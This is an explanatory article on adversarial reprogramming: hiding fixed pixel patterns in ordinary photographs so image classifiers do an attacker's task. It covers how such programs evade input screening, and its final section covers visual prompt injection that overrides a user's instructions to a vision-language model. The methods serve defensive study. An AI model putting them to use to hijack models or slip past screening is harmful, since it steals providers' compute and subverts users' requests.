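# Adversarial programs hidden in ordinary images, and what they mean for input screening

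## What an adversarial program is and what input screening does

An adversarial program is a fixed pattern that an attacker adds to the inputs of a machine-learning model so that the model performs a task of the attacker's choosing. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) introduced and named this attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. They took neural networks that sort photographs into categories such as "goldfish" and "ostrich" and made them count squares and recognise handwritten digits, without changing the networks themselves. In their basic experiments the pattern was a visible frame, but they also hid a program inside an ordinary photograph. Later attacks have hidden instructions in images given to models that take both pictures and text.

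Input screening is any check or treatment of an input, by software or by people, before the model acts on it. How well it can work against an adversarial program depends on how much the attacker changes the image, what they know about the model, and how many images they have to send.

### Images, perturbations and their size

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers. A colour picture has three numbers for each pixel, giving the strengths of red, green and blue, and each is usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Elsayed and colleagues used for square counting, has 268,203 numbers. Programmers often rescale these to run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, so research papers tend to give the size of a change as a fraction of 255.

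A perturbation is the difference between an altered image and the original, taken number by number. Suppose that three of the numbers in an image are 100, 150 and 200, and an attacker changes them to 103, 146 and 200. The perturbation is +3, −4 and 0. Researchers measure its size in several ways:

- The largest single change, written L∞, is 4.
- The total squared change is 9 + 16 + 0 = 25, and its square root, written L2, is 5.
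- The count of altered numbers, written L0, is 2.

An L∞ limit caps how much each number in the image can change but lets all of them change at once. An L2 limit allows a few large changes or many small ones. A sticker on a road sign has a small L0 because it covers few pixels, but its L∞ may be very large because it changes those pixels completely.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that an attack may make. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares 186 defended models at the customary budgets: an L∞ of 8/255 or an L2 of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, and an L∞ of 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. L∞ and L2 budgets have no simple conversion. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget, so Bunzel treats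 the L2 setting as the weaker threat. These budgets are conventions that make experiments comparable, and they don't measure what a person would notice.

### From a forced error to an installed task

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, use the usual formal version: an attacker starts from an image x with a known correct label and looks for another image within ε of x that the model misclassifies. The simplest way of finding one, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

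x_adv = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Its gradient shows whether to raise or lower each number in the image to increase the loss. The method changes each number by the full budget in that direction. This produces a wrong answer for one image, and the attacker repeats the process for the next.

An adversarial program has a different purpose. The attacker wants correct answers, to a question that the model's developers never posed. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, put this compactly. A network performs a task F, and the attacker wants a task G. The attacker looks for a way h_in of turning inputs for G into inputs for F, and a way h_out of turning the answers back, such that

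G ≈ h_out ∘ F ∘ h_in

which means: convert the input, run the network, convert the output. Both conversions should be cheap, or the attacker might as well build a model for G from scratch. One program serves every input of the new task, and the attacker does not need to know the right answer for any new input in advance.

Researchers had already found universal perturbations, single patterns that make a model misclassify many different natural images. Englert and Lazić distinguish adversarial programs from these by their goal. A program has to produce high accuracy on the attacker's task, which is much harder to do with one pattern.

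Elsayed and colleagues were most directly concerned with theft of computing power. In their example, an attacker turns a cloud photo service's image classifier into a solver of captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated sign-ups. They thought it a larger danger that an attacker might make a provider's model do work that the provider's rules forbid. Much of the research since then has been benign in intent. Under names such as "visual reprogramming" and "visual prompting", it uses the same technique to adapt an existing model cheaply to a new job, such as classifying medical images. Some of the best measurements of how far reprogramming can go come from people who were not studying attacks.

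### The frame method

Elsayed and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The small image that belongs to the new task goes in the centre of a larger canvas of the size the network expects, and the program fills the rest as a frame. In their notation the program is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is an array of adjustable numbers, one for each number in the full-size image. M is a mask with the value 0 in the central region and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry, so that the program is zero where the small image sits. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the range of the rescaled images on which the network was trained. The image that the attacker submits is

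X_adv = X̃ + P

where X̃ is the canvas with the small image in the middle. The mask is a convenience for display; by the authors' account the method works without it. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) describes both forms as current practice, a trainable frame around the image and a trainable pattern laid over it like a watermark.

The network still outputs its original labels, so the attacker also needs a mapping from those labels to answers for the new task. Elsayed and colleagues fixed this mapping beforehand, without trying to choose sensible pairs. For counting squares, they assigned the first ten ImageNet labels to the numbers one to ten, so "tench" meant one square, "goldfish" two, "white shark" three, and so on up to "ostrich" for ten.

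What remains is to find W. The attacker minimises

−log P(h_g(y_adv) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

Here y_adv is the correct answer to the new task, and h_g is the dictionary that matches it to an ImageNet label. The first term is small when the network gives that label a high probability. If the network gave all 1,000 labels equal probability, the term would be about 6.9 for each image. For a three-square image, it is 0.69 when the network gives "white shark" a probability of 50%, and 0.01 at 99%. The second term penalises large values in W to keep the program from fitting quirks of the training images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Adam optimisation algorithm adjusts W in small steps, 60,000 to 300,000 in these experiments, without changing the network's weights.

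In the counting task, each small image measured 36 by 36 pixels and contained one to ten white squares with black borders, placed at random on sixteen grid positions. The image filled about 1.4% of the canvas, and the frame filled the rest, which gave the attacker some 264,000 numbers to adjust. Once the frame was ready, the network did nearly all of the computation. The attacker only had to paste a new picture of squares into the frame, submit the result and look up which count the network's label stood for. The label "white shark", for example, meant three squares.

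The attacker had no reason to keep the frame subtle, and Elsayed and colleagues let its pixels take any valid value. A frame pixel can therefore differ from a mid-grey canvas by up to half of the full range, about sixteen times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255.

### Results on six networks

Elsayed and colleagues attacked six networks trained on ImageNet. They tried to make the networks count, classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection, and classify images from CIFAR-10. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they measured accuracy on test images that weren't used to make the program.

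| Network | Counting squares | MNIST (test) | CIFAR-10 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either of the ten-class picture sets. Accuracy was only slightly higher on the training images than on the test images (97.81% against 97.53% for Inception V3 on MNIST), so the programs had not simply memorised their examples. Accuracy also stayed almost the same when the pixels of the MNIST images were scrambled, which destroys any resemblance to a photograph, so the networks did not rely on the digits looking like digits.

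These results date from 2018, and the modest CIFAR-10 figures have since been exceeded. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) lists 63.0% for a ResNet-18 network with an arbitrary dictionary of the 2018 kind. Its own method reaches 86.2% with the same network and 95.3% with a larger one, ResNeXt-101. The method leaves the input pattern at its starting value and replaces the fixed dictionary with a fitted formula that computes the most likely answer for the new task from all 1,000 of the network's output scores. On a set of house-number photographs, however, the older approach did slightly better with ResNet-18 (73.5% against 72.3%). Checks on the incoming image cannot affect this formula, because it runs on the attacker's own computer after the network has answered. It does require the service to return its full list of scores and not only the top label.

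Reprogramming can also fail. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried fourteen combinations of network, original task and new task, and accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 98.1%. Large networks trained on ImageNet could be reprogrammed to classify Arabic or Chinese digits with at least 90% accuracy. A small network trained on Chinese digits reached only 19.1% on Arabic ones, although the two tasks look alike. Shrinking the frame reduced accuracy less than one might expect. For one ImageNet network on MNIST, cutting the program from 224 to 64 pixels across lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 70.6%.

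Zheng and colleagues explain the spread by how well the gradients of the new task's images agree. An image's gradient is the direction that would push it towards its assigned label. One shared pattern can serve all the images if their gradients largely agree, but no shared pattern will do much if they cancel out. They found a correlation of 0.98 between this agreement and final accuracy. Englert and Lazić point out that the correlation holds only for agreement measured after the program has been optimised. It was not significant when agreement was measured beforehand, so a defender cannot readily use it to tell which models are at risk. The rougher pattern in the data, that large models trained on rich data are easy to repurpose for simple tasks, is more useful.

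Researchers disagree about whether a network must be trained to be open to the attack. In the 2018 experiments, only one of the six networks came close to its trained accuracy on MNIST when given random weights. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original task matters, but allowed that badly scaled random weights might instead explain the low accuracy. Englert and Lazić's experiments favour that explanation. They chose suitable starting values for the layers that normalise signals inside the network, and reprogrammed six untrained architectures to accuracies not far below those of the trained ones.

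### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

That a frame of coloured pixels can change what a network computes about the picture inside it is odd enough to need an explanation. Elsayed and colleagues give part of one by showing where it could not happen. A linear model multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Write the picture as x̃, the program as θ, and their respective weights as v₁ and v₂. The output is then

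v₁ᵀx̃ + v₂ᵀθ

The program appears only in the second term, which has the same value whatever the picture shows. It can push the model towards the same answer for every image, such as "white shark", but it cannot change how the model weighs the picture's pixels. The program can give the model a new task only if it interacts with the picture, which requires a nonlinear model.

The ReLU unit, a common nonlinear building block of deep networks, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A program that contributes a large negative amount to that sum holds the unit at zero for every picture, which in effect removes it from the network. Englert and Lazić use this in a proof about two-layer networks with random weights. They divide the units into those that help with the new task and those that hurt, then construct a program that suppresses the second group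 and leaves the first untouched. If the network has no more units than input numbers, and the task meets certain conditions, accuracy on a simple two-class problem can be made arbitrarily close to 100%. The proof covers only toy networks and toy data, but it illustrates how "programming" a network can mean choosing which of its existing parts to use.

Ordinary adversarial examples differ in this respect. Elsayed and colleagues note that attacks that treat the network as linear are enough to cause many errors, because hundreds of thousands of small changes in the right directions add up. Zheng and colleagues also use a linear approximation, but of the loss around the unmodified images, to estimate how much a shared pattern can achieve. They do not claim that a linear network could be reprogrammed.

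### Adversarial training as a defence

The best-studied protection against adversarial examples changes the model and leaves the input alone. In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model to answer them correctly. As a formula, the developer looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, θ, y) ]

The inner part finds the worst perturbation δ within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the weights to do well even then.

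Elsayed and colleagues tested an adversarially trained Inception V3 network. Their program turned it into an MNIST classifier with 97.52% test accuracy, against 97.53% for the ordinary version. This comparison slightly overstates the attack's success against the defended network, because that program was optimised for 100,000 steps rather than 60,000 and with a lighter penalty on W. More importantly, the defence was weak even against ordinary adversarial examples, which it was designed to resist. Elsayed and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues for the training method, and that paper is largely about how such models fail. One adversarially trained Inception V3 misclassified 26.6% of images under the one-step attack used in its training, not much above its 22.0% on clean images. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before the same attack, the error rose to 64.8%. Their improved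 variant did no better against an attacker with the model's weights.

So the 2018 test provides little evidence about stronger forms of adversarial training. Elsayed and colleagues give a reason to expect limited help from those too. The training prepares a model for small perturbations that cause errors, and a visible frame is neither small nor meant to cause an error. In *Exploring Visual Prompting*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) studied benign uses of the technique on three robust ImageNet models. All three could still be adapted to new tasks through their inputs, though with lower accuracy than an ordinary model. The learned patterns resembled noise on ordinary models but had recognisable shapes and textures on robust ones.

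Adversarial training has made real progress against small perturbations, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, which covers entries up to 2024, classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, about six points below the 99.5% that the best undefended models reach. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% under a standard battery of attacks at 8/255.

Other defences also work inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, split a network into blocks, give each block several interchangeable versions, and pick one at random for every input, so an attacker has no fixed target to optimise against. They describe this as the first defence against adversarial reprogramming. Screening is of interest partly because an operator can put it in front of an existing model without rebuilding the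 model.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights and can compute gradients directly, as in the frame method. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, which makes the attack harder but still possible. The attacker can estimate the gradient by repeatedly changing the pattern a little and checking whether the model's answers improve, a method *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* calls zeroth-order optimisation. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) credits earlier work with showing that reprogramming succeeds with black-box access. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extends reprogramming to text classifiers, with either kind of access.

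An attacker who lacks a model's weights can also try transfer, which means computing an attack on one model, the surrogate, and using it against another. Tramèr and colleagues measured how well this works for one-step adversarial examples with a budget of 16/256. Inception V3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 69.6% of images perturbed using its own weights, and 43.8% of images perturbed using a related network, Inception V4. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that perturbations built in several steps transfer somewhat less well than those built in one. These results are for attacks that force errors, and a whole program may not transfer as easily. Elsayed and colleagues made a separate program for each network, and the programs for the Inception family looked unlike those for the ResNet family.

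For the defender, these routes differ mainly in the evidence they leave. An attacker who estimates gradients by trial and error sends the target a long run of similar queries, while one who works on a surrogate can do all the preparation where the defender can't see it.

### Four kinds of screening

In human review, a person looks at the image and decides whether it seems suspicious. A single-image detector is software that examines each image on its own and flags those with signs of tampering. Purification alters every image before the model processes it, for example by blurring, compressing or regenerating it, to try to destroy any perturbation while keeping the content. Stateful detection records queries and looks for series that resemble an attack in progress.

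Human review and both kinds of detection give a verdict on each input, and two rates measure how good those verdicts are. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the screen flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. A detector that flags 90 of 100 adversarial images and 20 of 1,000 ordinary ones has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Most detectors compute a score and flag any input that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold can catch more attacks but also stops more harmless images, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate. Purification gives no verdict. It fails when an attack survives the treatment or when the treatment makes the model misread an ordinary image.

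Both rates also depend on who is attacking. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it, for instance by adding the detector's score to the loss that the optimisation minimises. A screen may flag few of these attacks even if it flags nearly every attack from people unaware of it.

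## How a program is hidden inside a photograph

Anyone who opened an image of a small digit inside a large coloured frame would see that something was odd. The first version of the paper by Elsayed and colleagues, from June 2018, does nothing to hide the program. The final version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019, adds three experiments on making it harder to see. All three use an Inception V3 network to classify MNIST digits, a task on which a visible frame had reached 97.5% accuracy.

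### The experiments on Inception V3

Elsayed and colleagues first shrank the frame. Even a very small program still worked, though less accurately. They then let the program change each pixel value by only a small percentage of the full range. This made the program nearly imperceptible, and the network still classified the digits. But the digit was still visible, so a viewer would have seen a handwritten 5 on an almost uniform background.

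In the last experiment, the researchers hid the digit too. They made it and the program faint and added both to a photograph from ImageNet, the cover image. The network still sorted the hidden digits, again with lower accuracy. The researchers judged the result very similar to the original photograph, but they did not show the images to a panel of viewers or run a detector on them.

The text of the paper gives no accuracies for these experiments, so it does not show how much accuracy an attacker loses by hiding the program. The results of Zheng and colleagues on other networks are a rough guide to the effect of shrinking the frame. With AlexNet, an older ImageNet network, cutting the program from 224 to 64 pixels across lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 76.5% on MNIST and from 97.2% to 88.4% on Chinese digits. An MNIST digit is 28 pixels across, so the smaller frame around it had about 7% as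 many pixels as the larger one. A small frame at full strength is still conspicuous, so the program must be faint everywhere for the image to pass as a photograph.

### The formula for a hidden program

Elsayed and colleagues extend the frame method with two equations:

P_X = α · tanh( shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M) )

X_adv = clip( X_photo + P_X, [0, 1] )

X̃ is again the canvas with the digit in the middle, W is the array of adjustable numbers, and M is the mask, which is 0 over the digit and 1 elsewhere.

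The shuffle moves every pixel to a new position, using the same reordering for every digit. Without it, a faint 5 might be visible in the middle of the photograph. The mask covers the whole canvas and is reordered in the same way, so the digit's 784 pixels are scattered among 89,401 positions, and the program is zero wherever one of them lands. Scrambling alone does little to reduce accuracy, since the networks had classified scrambled digits about as well as normal ones when the program was visible.

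The factor α shrinks the range of tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. If α is 0.05, the program can raise or lower a pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 levels. A pixel value of 153, which is 0.6 on that scale, can therefore move to anything between 0.55 and 0.65. The digit is slightly fainter, because a digit pixel with the value 1 becomes 0.76 after tanh and 0.038 after scaling, or about 10 levels.

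Next, the attacker adds the photograph. Elsayed and colleagues picked one at random and used it for every digit. The photograph and the program therefore stay the same across queries, while a few hundred scattered pixels change. A defender could look for this pattern by comparing queries.

Clipping cuts off any value below 0 or above 1 so that the result is still a valid image. On the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel at 250 can fall by 13 levels but rise by only 5. Bright skies and deep shadows therefore leave less room for a program than mid-tones do. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose the photograph deliberately, or hide the data with something more elaborate than a shuffle, but they tried neither.

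The attacker then adjusts W to minimise the same loss as before. This is much harder than with the visible frame, because at an α of 0.05 each program pixel can vary over only a tenth of the range it had there, and all the detail in the photograph interferes with the digit.

### Why many faint changes can be enough

Zheng and colleagues explain how small changes can have a large effect by approximating the loss with a straight line. Write δ for the program and g for the gradient of the loss, averaged over all the images in the attacker's task. For small changes,

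L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ · g

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If no number in the image may move by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every one of them by the full ε, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss then falls by

ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

The sum of absolute values is called the L1 norm. It is the "dual" of the L∞ norm that sets the limit, meaning that the L1 norm of g is the largest value δ · g can take when no entry of δ exceeds 1 in size. If the attacker's limit is on the L2 norm instead, the fall is ε times the L2 norm of g, because L2 is its own dual.

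A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that a network starts out giving ten possible answers equal probability, which is a loss of about 2.3. The attacker wants a loss of 0.1, at which the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 90%. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the entries of g need an average size of

2.2 / (0.0314 × 150,528) ≈ 0.00047

Moving a single number by the full eight levels then lowers the loss by only about 0.000015, but making all 150,528 such moves together lowers it by 2.2.

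The moves have to go in the right directions. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the effects would cancel. If the entries of g were all the same size, the typical net change would be smaller by a factor of √150,528, or about 388, and the loss would shift by roughly 0.006. This is why random noise of the same strength barely affects a network. It also suggests why large inputs are easier to attack. If the entries of g were as large for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 numbers, the same budget would lower the loss by about 0.045.

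The straight-line approximation is most reliable for small changes, but Zheng and colleagues used visible frames with the full range of pixel values in all fourteen of their reprogramming tasks. They extend the formula to faint overlays, which shows how a hidden program could work in theory. They did not test any faint overlays, so we cannot tell from their results how accurate such a program would be.

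### Conflict between images

The calculation above uses the average gradient, which shrinks when the images' gradients disagree. Zheng and colleagues measure their agreement with a ratio they call gradient alignment:

r = ‖g‖₁ / (average of ‖gᵢ‖₁ over the images)

where gᵢ is the gradient for image i. This has a practical meaning. If an attacker could make a separate perturbation for each image, the loss would fall on average by ε times the bottom line of the fraction. One shared pattern achieves ε times the top line. In the linear approximation, then, r is the share of the tailored attack's effect that a single program can obtain. At an r of 0.2, the program needs five times the budget for the same fall in loss.

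In the four tasks that Zheng and colleagues count as clear successes, r was between 0.19 and 0.21 after optimisation. When AlexNet classified CIFAR-10 pictures, r was 0.11 and accuracy was 46.0%. They calculated these ratios for frames, so the numbers may not apply to overlays. Still, the ratios suggest that a hidden program is likely to need much more room than an ordinary adversarial example.

Two gradients can give a high r without resembling each other. The gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have their nonzero entries in different positions, so their average keeps both at half strength, and r is 1. r can reach 1 only if the gradients never have opposite signs at the same position in the image. Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that perpendicular gradients are enough for perfect alignment is therefore slightly too strong. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their second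 entries cancel, so r is only 0.5.

The failure that prompted the study shows the effect of conflict. CWNet, a small network trained on Chinese digits, reached only 19.1% accuracy on Arabic ones. Its size cannot be the whole reason, because the much larger AlexNet, trained on the same Chinese digits, reached only 21.8%. Zheng and colleagues argue that even a large network learns a simple function from a small set of simple images, which gives the attacker less to exploit.

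Before optimisation, these two failed tasks had the highest alignment of all fourteen, at 0.93 and 0.92. Afterwards both were at about 0.05. Zheng and colleagues observe that a network tends to put all the digits into one or a few classes at first, because they sit on the same blank background. A plausible explanation is that the gradients aligned at that stage because nearly every image had to be moved out of the same wrong class. A program can do that easily by lowering that class's score for every image. It must then tell the digits apart, and different images require conflicting changes to the program. This would also explain why, as Englert and Lazić found, alignment before optimisation does not predict success.

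A network's accuracy without a program made little difference to its accuracy with one. EfficientNet, another ImageNet network, put 5.3% of the Chinese digits into their assigned classes before Zheng and colleagues added a program, and 98.1% afterwards.

### How this fits with the linear case

Zheng and colleagues use a linear approximation to explain why reprogramming works, which is consistent with Elsayed and colleagues' finding that nobody can reprogram a linear model. Zheng and colleagues approximate the loss around each image separately, and in a nonlinear network the gradient can point in a different direction for each image. In a linear model, the program affects the score in the same way whatever the picture shows.

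Suppose a linear model has two possible answers, A and B, with an equal number of pictures for each, and currently gives every picture an even chance of being either. Any change to the program that raises the score for A helps with the A pictures and hurts equally with the B pictures. The gradients are exact opposites and average to zero, so r is zero, and the formula correctly predicts that a program can do nothing in this case.

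A very small nonlinear network behaves differently. Let the picture x be a single number, 0 or 1, and let the attacker control two numbers, a and b. The network's score is

relu(x + a) − relu(x + b)

where relu leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With a and b at 0, the two parts cancel and the score is 0 for either picture. Now set b to −1. The score becomes 1 − 0 = 1 when x is 1, and 0 − 0 = 0 when x is 0, so a network that had ignored the picture now reports what it is. Without relu, the score would be (x + a) − (x + b) = a − b, which is 1 for both pictures. The program works by switching off the second unit, which had been cancelling out the picture.

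The numbers a and b act as biases, the constants that a network's units add to their weighted sums. Elsayed and colleagues note that adding a pattern to an image has the same effect as changing the biases in the network's first layer. In a convolutional network, an added pattern gives the attacker some extra freedom because it can vary from place to place, while each bias normally applies across the whole image.

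Hiding the program makes the linear problem more serious. When a single photograph conceals both program and digit, every image the attacker submits lies within α of that photograph. If the network responded linearly to all changes of that size, the program could only shift the scores in the same way for every digit. Accuracy well above chance is therefore hard to explain unless the network is noticeably nonlinear even within that small region, for instance because many of its units are close to switching on or off. Elsayed and colleagues cite theoretical work that makes this more believable. Under some settings, the number of different output patterns along a path through input space grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

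The optimisation can follow such bends because it recalculates the gradients after every small step, but it may not find a good program. Elsayed and colleagues got only modest results on CIFAR-10 with visible frames, and they could not say whether an input pattern is too limited for the task or the optimisation had failed to find a good one. The lower accuracy of hidden programs could have either cause too.

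### When training closes the door

Englert and Lazić prove that training can make a network impossible to reprogram for many tasks. They consider a two-layer network that learns to separate two classes of data. Any two examples from the same class point in broadly similar directions, and examples from different classes are perpendicular or point away from each other. If training continues indefinitely, every unit in the network ends up aligned with one of two directions, v₊ for one class or v₋ for the other, or else drops out. The whole network then amounts to

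relu(v₊ · x) − relu(v₋ · x)

Its answer depends on which of two weighted sums is larger, as in a linear model, so there is no longer a useful choice of units to switch on and off.

The proof concerns a simplified version of MNIST in which every pixel is either black or white. Each class has its own pattern, and each pixel matches the pattern with a probability of ½ + τ. For a given way of translating the network's labels, the result applies to the half of all such tasks that run against the direction the network has learned. On those tasks, no program of any size can exceed

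½ + ½ · exp(−2dτ² cos²β)

where d is the number of pixels and β is the angle between the task's direction and the network's. Say that each pixel matches its pattern 60% of the time, so τ is 0.1, and that cos β is −0.1. The limit is 56.8% for 10,000 pixels and 50.002% for 50,000, which is as good as guessing. When the directions are almost perpendicular, the limit approaches 100% and rules out nothing.

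CWNet's failure may be a real example of this, since that network had also learned a simple function from simple data, but nobody has established the connection. Englert and Lazić leave experiments on whether long training has this effect to future work.

Englert and Lazić also experimented on untrained networks. They left the random weights unchanged and ran one batch of 50 images of pure noise through each network to set its normalisation layers. Accuracy on MNIST then ranged from 72.0% for ResNet-152V2 to 91.8% for EfficientNet-B0, averaged over five random versions of each.

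In those runs they enlarged the digit to the size of the whole image and blended it with the program, instead of putting it inside a frame. The digit had about 4.6% of the weight and the program had the rest. Blending was more reliable than framing in their tests, and the best results usually came when the program was much stronger than the digit. So a network can pick up a digit that a person would see only faintly. But the program in these images was almost at full strength, and an attacker who wants the result to pass for a photograph has to make both the digit and the program faint.

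### A measurement with text and DNA

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, measured how much accuracy a different attack loses when its program is hidden. They made image classifiers sort reviews, news articles and DNA sequences. The attacker learns a small square of pixel values for each word or DNA letter. To classify a review, the attacker lays the squares for its words side by side to form an image of 384 by 384 pixels. In the hidden version, the attacker scales down the pixel values of this mosaic and adds them to a randomly chosen ImageNet photograph, so that no pixel value in the photograph changes by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

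That is 25.5 levels out of 255, about three times the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and six times the one for ImageNet. A pixel value of 153 could become anything from about 128 to 178. Neekhara and colleagues also allowed twice as many optimisation steps for the hidden programs as for the visible ones.

The table below shows their results for two of the networks. The last column gives the better result from two simple classifiers that count words or letters, or short runs of them, without using an image network.

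| Task | Inception V3, visible | Inception V3, hidden | EfficientNet-B4, visible | EfficientNet-B4, hidden | Counting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (2 classes) | 89.19% | 81.33% | 93.47% | 81.23% | 92.93% |
| IMDB film reviews (2) | 80.67% | 71.22% | 87.26% | 81.42% | 88.52% |
| AG news topics (4) | 89.78% | 78.93% | 90.46% | 84.03% | 90.92% |
| DBPedia topics (14) | 95.70% | 81.46% | 96.77% | 79.53% | 97.16% |
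| Splice, DNA (3) | 95.10% | 94.89% | 92.04% | 91.55% | 72.24% |
| H3, DNA (2) | 80.29% | 75.55% | 80.16% | 75.42% | 78.89% |

Hiding the program lowered accuracy by about 6 to 17 percentage points on the text tasks and by almost nothing on Splice, which involves finding where cells cut and rejoin genetic sequences. The Splice test set has only 490 sequences, so Inception V3's drop amounts to one extra mistake. A vision transformer, a more recent kind of image network, did better than both of these networks on every hidden task, with accuracies from 76.62% to 95.10%.

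The size of the squares may explain part of the difference between tasks. Neekhara and colleagues made them as large as the longest sequence allowed. By that rule, the 60 DNA letters in the Splice task leave room for squares 48 pixels across, so each letter controls 6,912 numbers in the image. The H3 task has 500 letters, so its squares are 16 pixels across and each letter controls 768 numbers. Because a Splice letter controls nine times as many numbers, it can have a large combined effect even when each change is faint. The tasks also differ in other ways, and no experiment isolates the effect of square size.

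The hidden attack does not seem a good way to steal computing power for most of these tasks. An attacker who wanted to sort reviews or news would do better with a word-counting program on their own computer than with a hidden program, even one for the vision transformer. The exception is splice, where the hidden programs beat letter counting by about 20 points, and those for Inception V3 and the vision transformer also slightly exceeded the 93.26% accuracy of the best small neural network that Neekhara and colleagues trained from scratch. An attacker might accept poor accuracy for other reasons, such as getting a provider's model to do forbidden work unnoticed, but these experiments did not test that.

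The attack also differs from an adversarial program in the strict sense, because the attacker learns a separate pattern for every word instead of one fixed pattern. This avoids the obstacle that linear models present. Even a linear network could separate good reviews from bad ones by adding up the effects of the squares, if the square for "excellent" raised the score and the square for "dreadful" lowered it. High accuracy on reviews is therefore weak evidence that a fixed faint pattern can change how a network processes its input. Splice is better evidence that the network itself contributes something, because the order of the letters matters there and counting them works poorly.

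Neekhara and colleagues also chose the labels to suit the photograph. They ran the unaltered photograph through the network, ranked its 1,000 labels by score, and divided the highest-ranking labels among the answers to the new task, ten to each. The faint pattern then only had to change the order of labels that already scored relatively high. Under Elsayed and colleagues' rule of using the first ten labels, the pattern would have to make the network label a photograph of a teapot, for example, as a tench or an ostrich, which requires a larger change in the scores. Once the program is ready, the attacker needs only the network's top label for each image, so a service can't stop this attack by withholding its full list of scores.

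Like Elsayed and colleagues, they used one cover image for everything and reported no tests with human viewers or detectors.

### Dependence on the network's weights

In both sets of concealment experiments, the attacker has white-box access. It is not known whether a program hidden using one network's weights would work on another, and the little evidence from visible programs suggests that it may not. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, a 2018 blog post, describes a program that turned ResNet-18 into an MNIST classifier with 96.81% accuracy. Given the same program, AlexNet labelled almost every image "jigsaw puzzle", whatever the digit. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 gave similar results, even though they are larger versions of ResNet-18.

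The same author photographed one of the images, a 5 inside its program, with a phone and gave the photo to the original ResNet-18. The network should have answered "Egyptian cat", the label that stood for 5, but it answered "jigsaw puzzle" again. This was an informal test of one picture. However, the program was at full strength, and the author had smoothed it by blurring during the optimisation. A pattern confined to a dozen or so levels has less margin for the changes a camera introduces.

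## Hidden images that steer vision-language models

The networks in the reprogramming experiments could only answer with a label from a fixed list, so an attacker had to build a new task out of those labels. A vision-language model takes an image and text as input, answers in words, and is trained to follow instructions. An attacker who puts an instruction in the image can therefore use the abilities the model already has. In this attack, called visual prompt injection, content in an image makes the model follow the attacker's instruction instead of the user's.

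### How an image can carry an instruction

A language model works on lists of numbers. It converts each token of text, a word or part of a word, into such a list, its embedding. A vision-language model adds a vision encoder, a network that converts the image into more lists of the same kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, describe the whole process with a formula that amounts to

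answer = D( T(p) ⊕ V(x) )

Here p is the user's text and x is the image. T and V are the text and vision encoders, ⊕ joins their outputs into one sequence, and D is the language model that generates the answer. The formula has no separate channel for instructions, and the output of V enters D alongside the user's request.

Text embeddings come from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker who works in text has to choose among existing tokens. Pixel values offer much finer control, and small changes to them can produce embeddings that match no word. Researchers already knew that freely adjusted embeddings, or "soft prompts", can steer a language model very effectively. Zhang and colleagues showed that an image can deliver a soft prompt, which nobody can type into a chat window.

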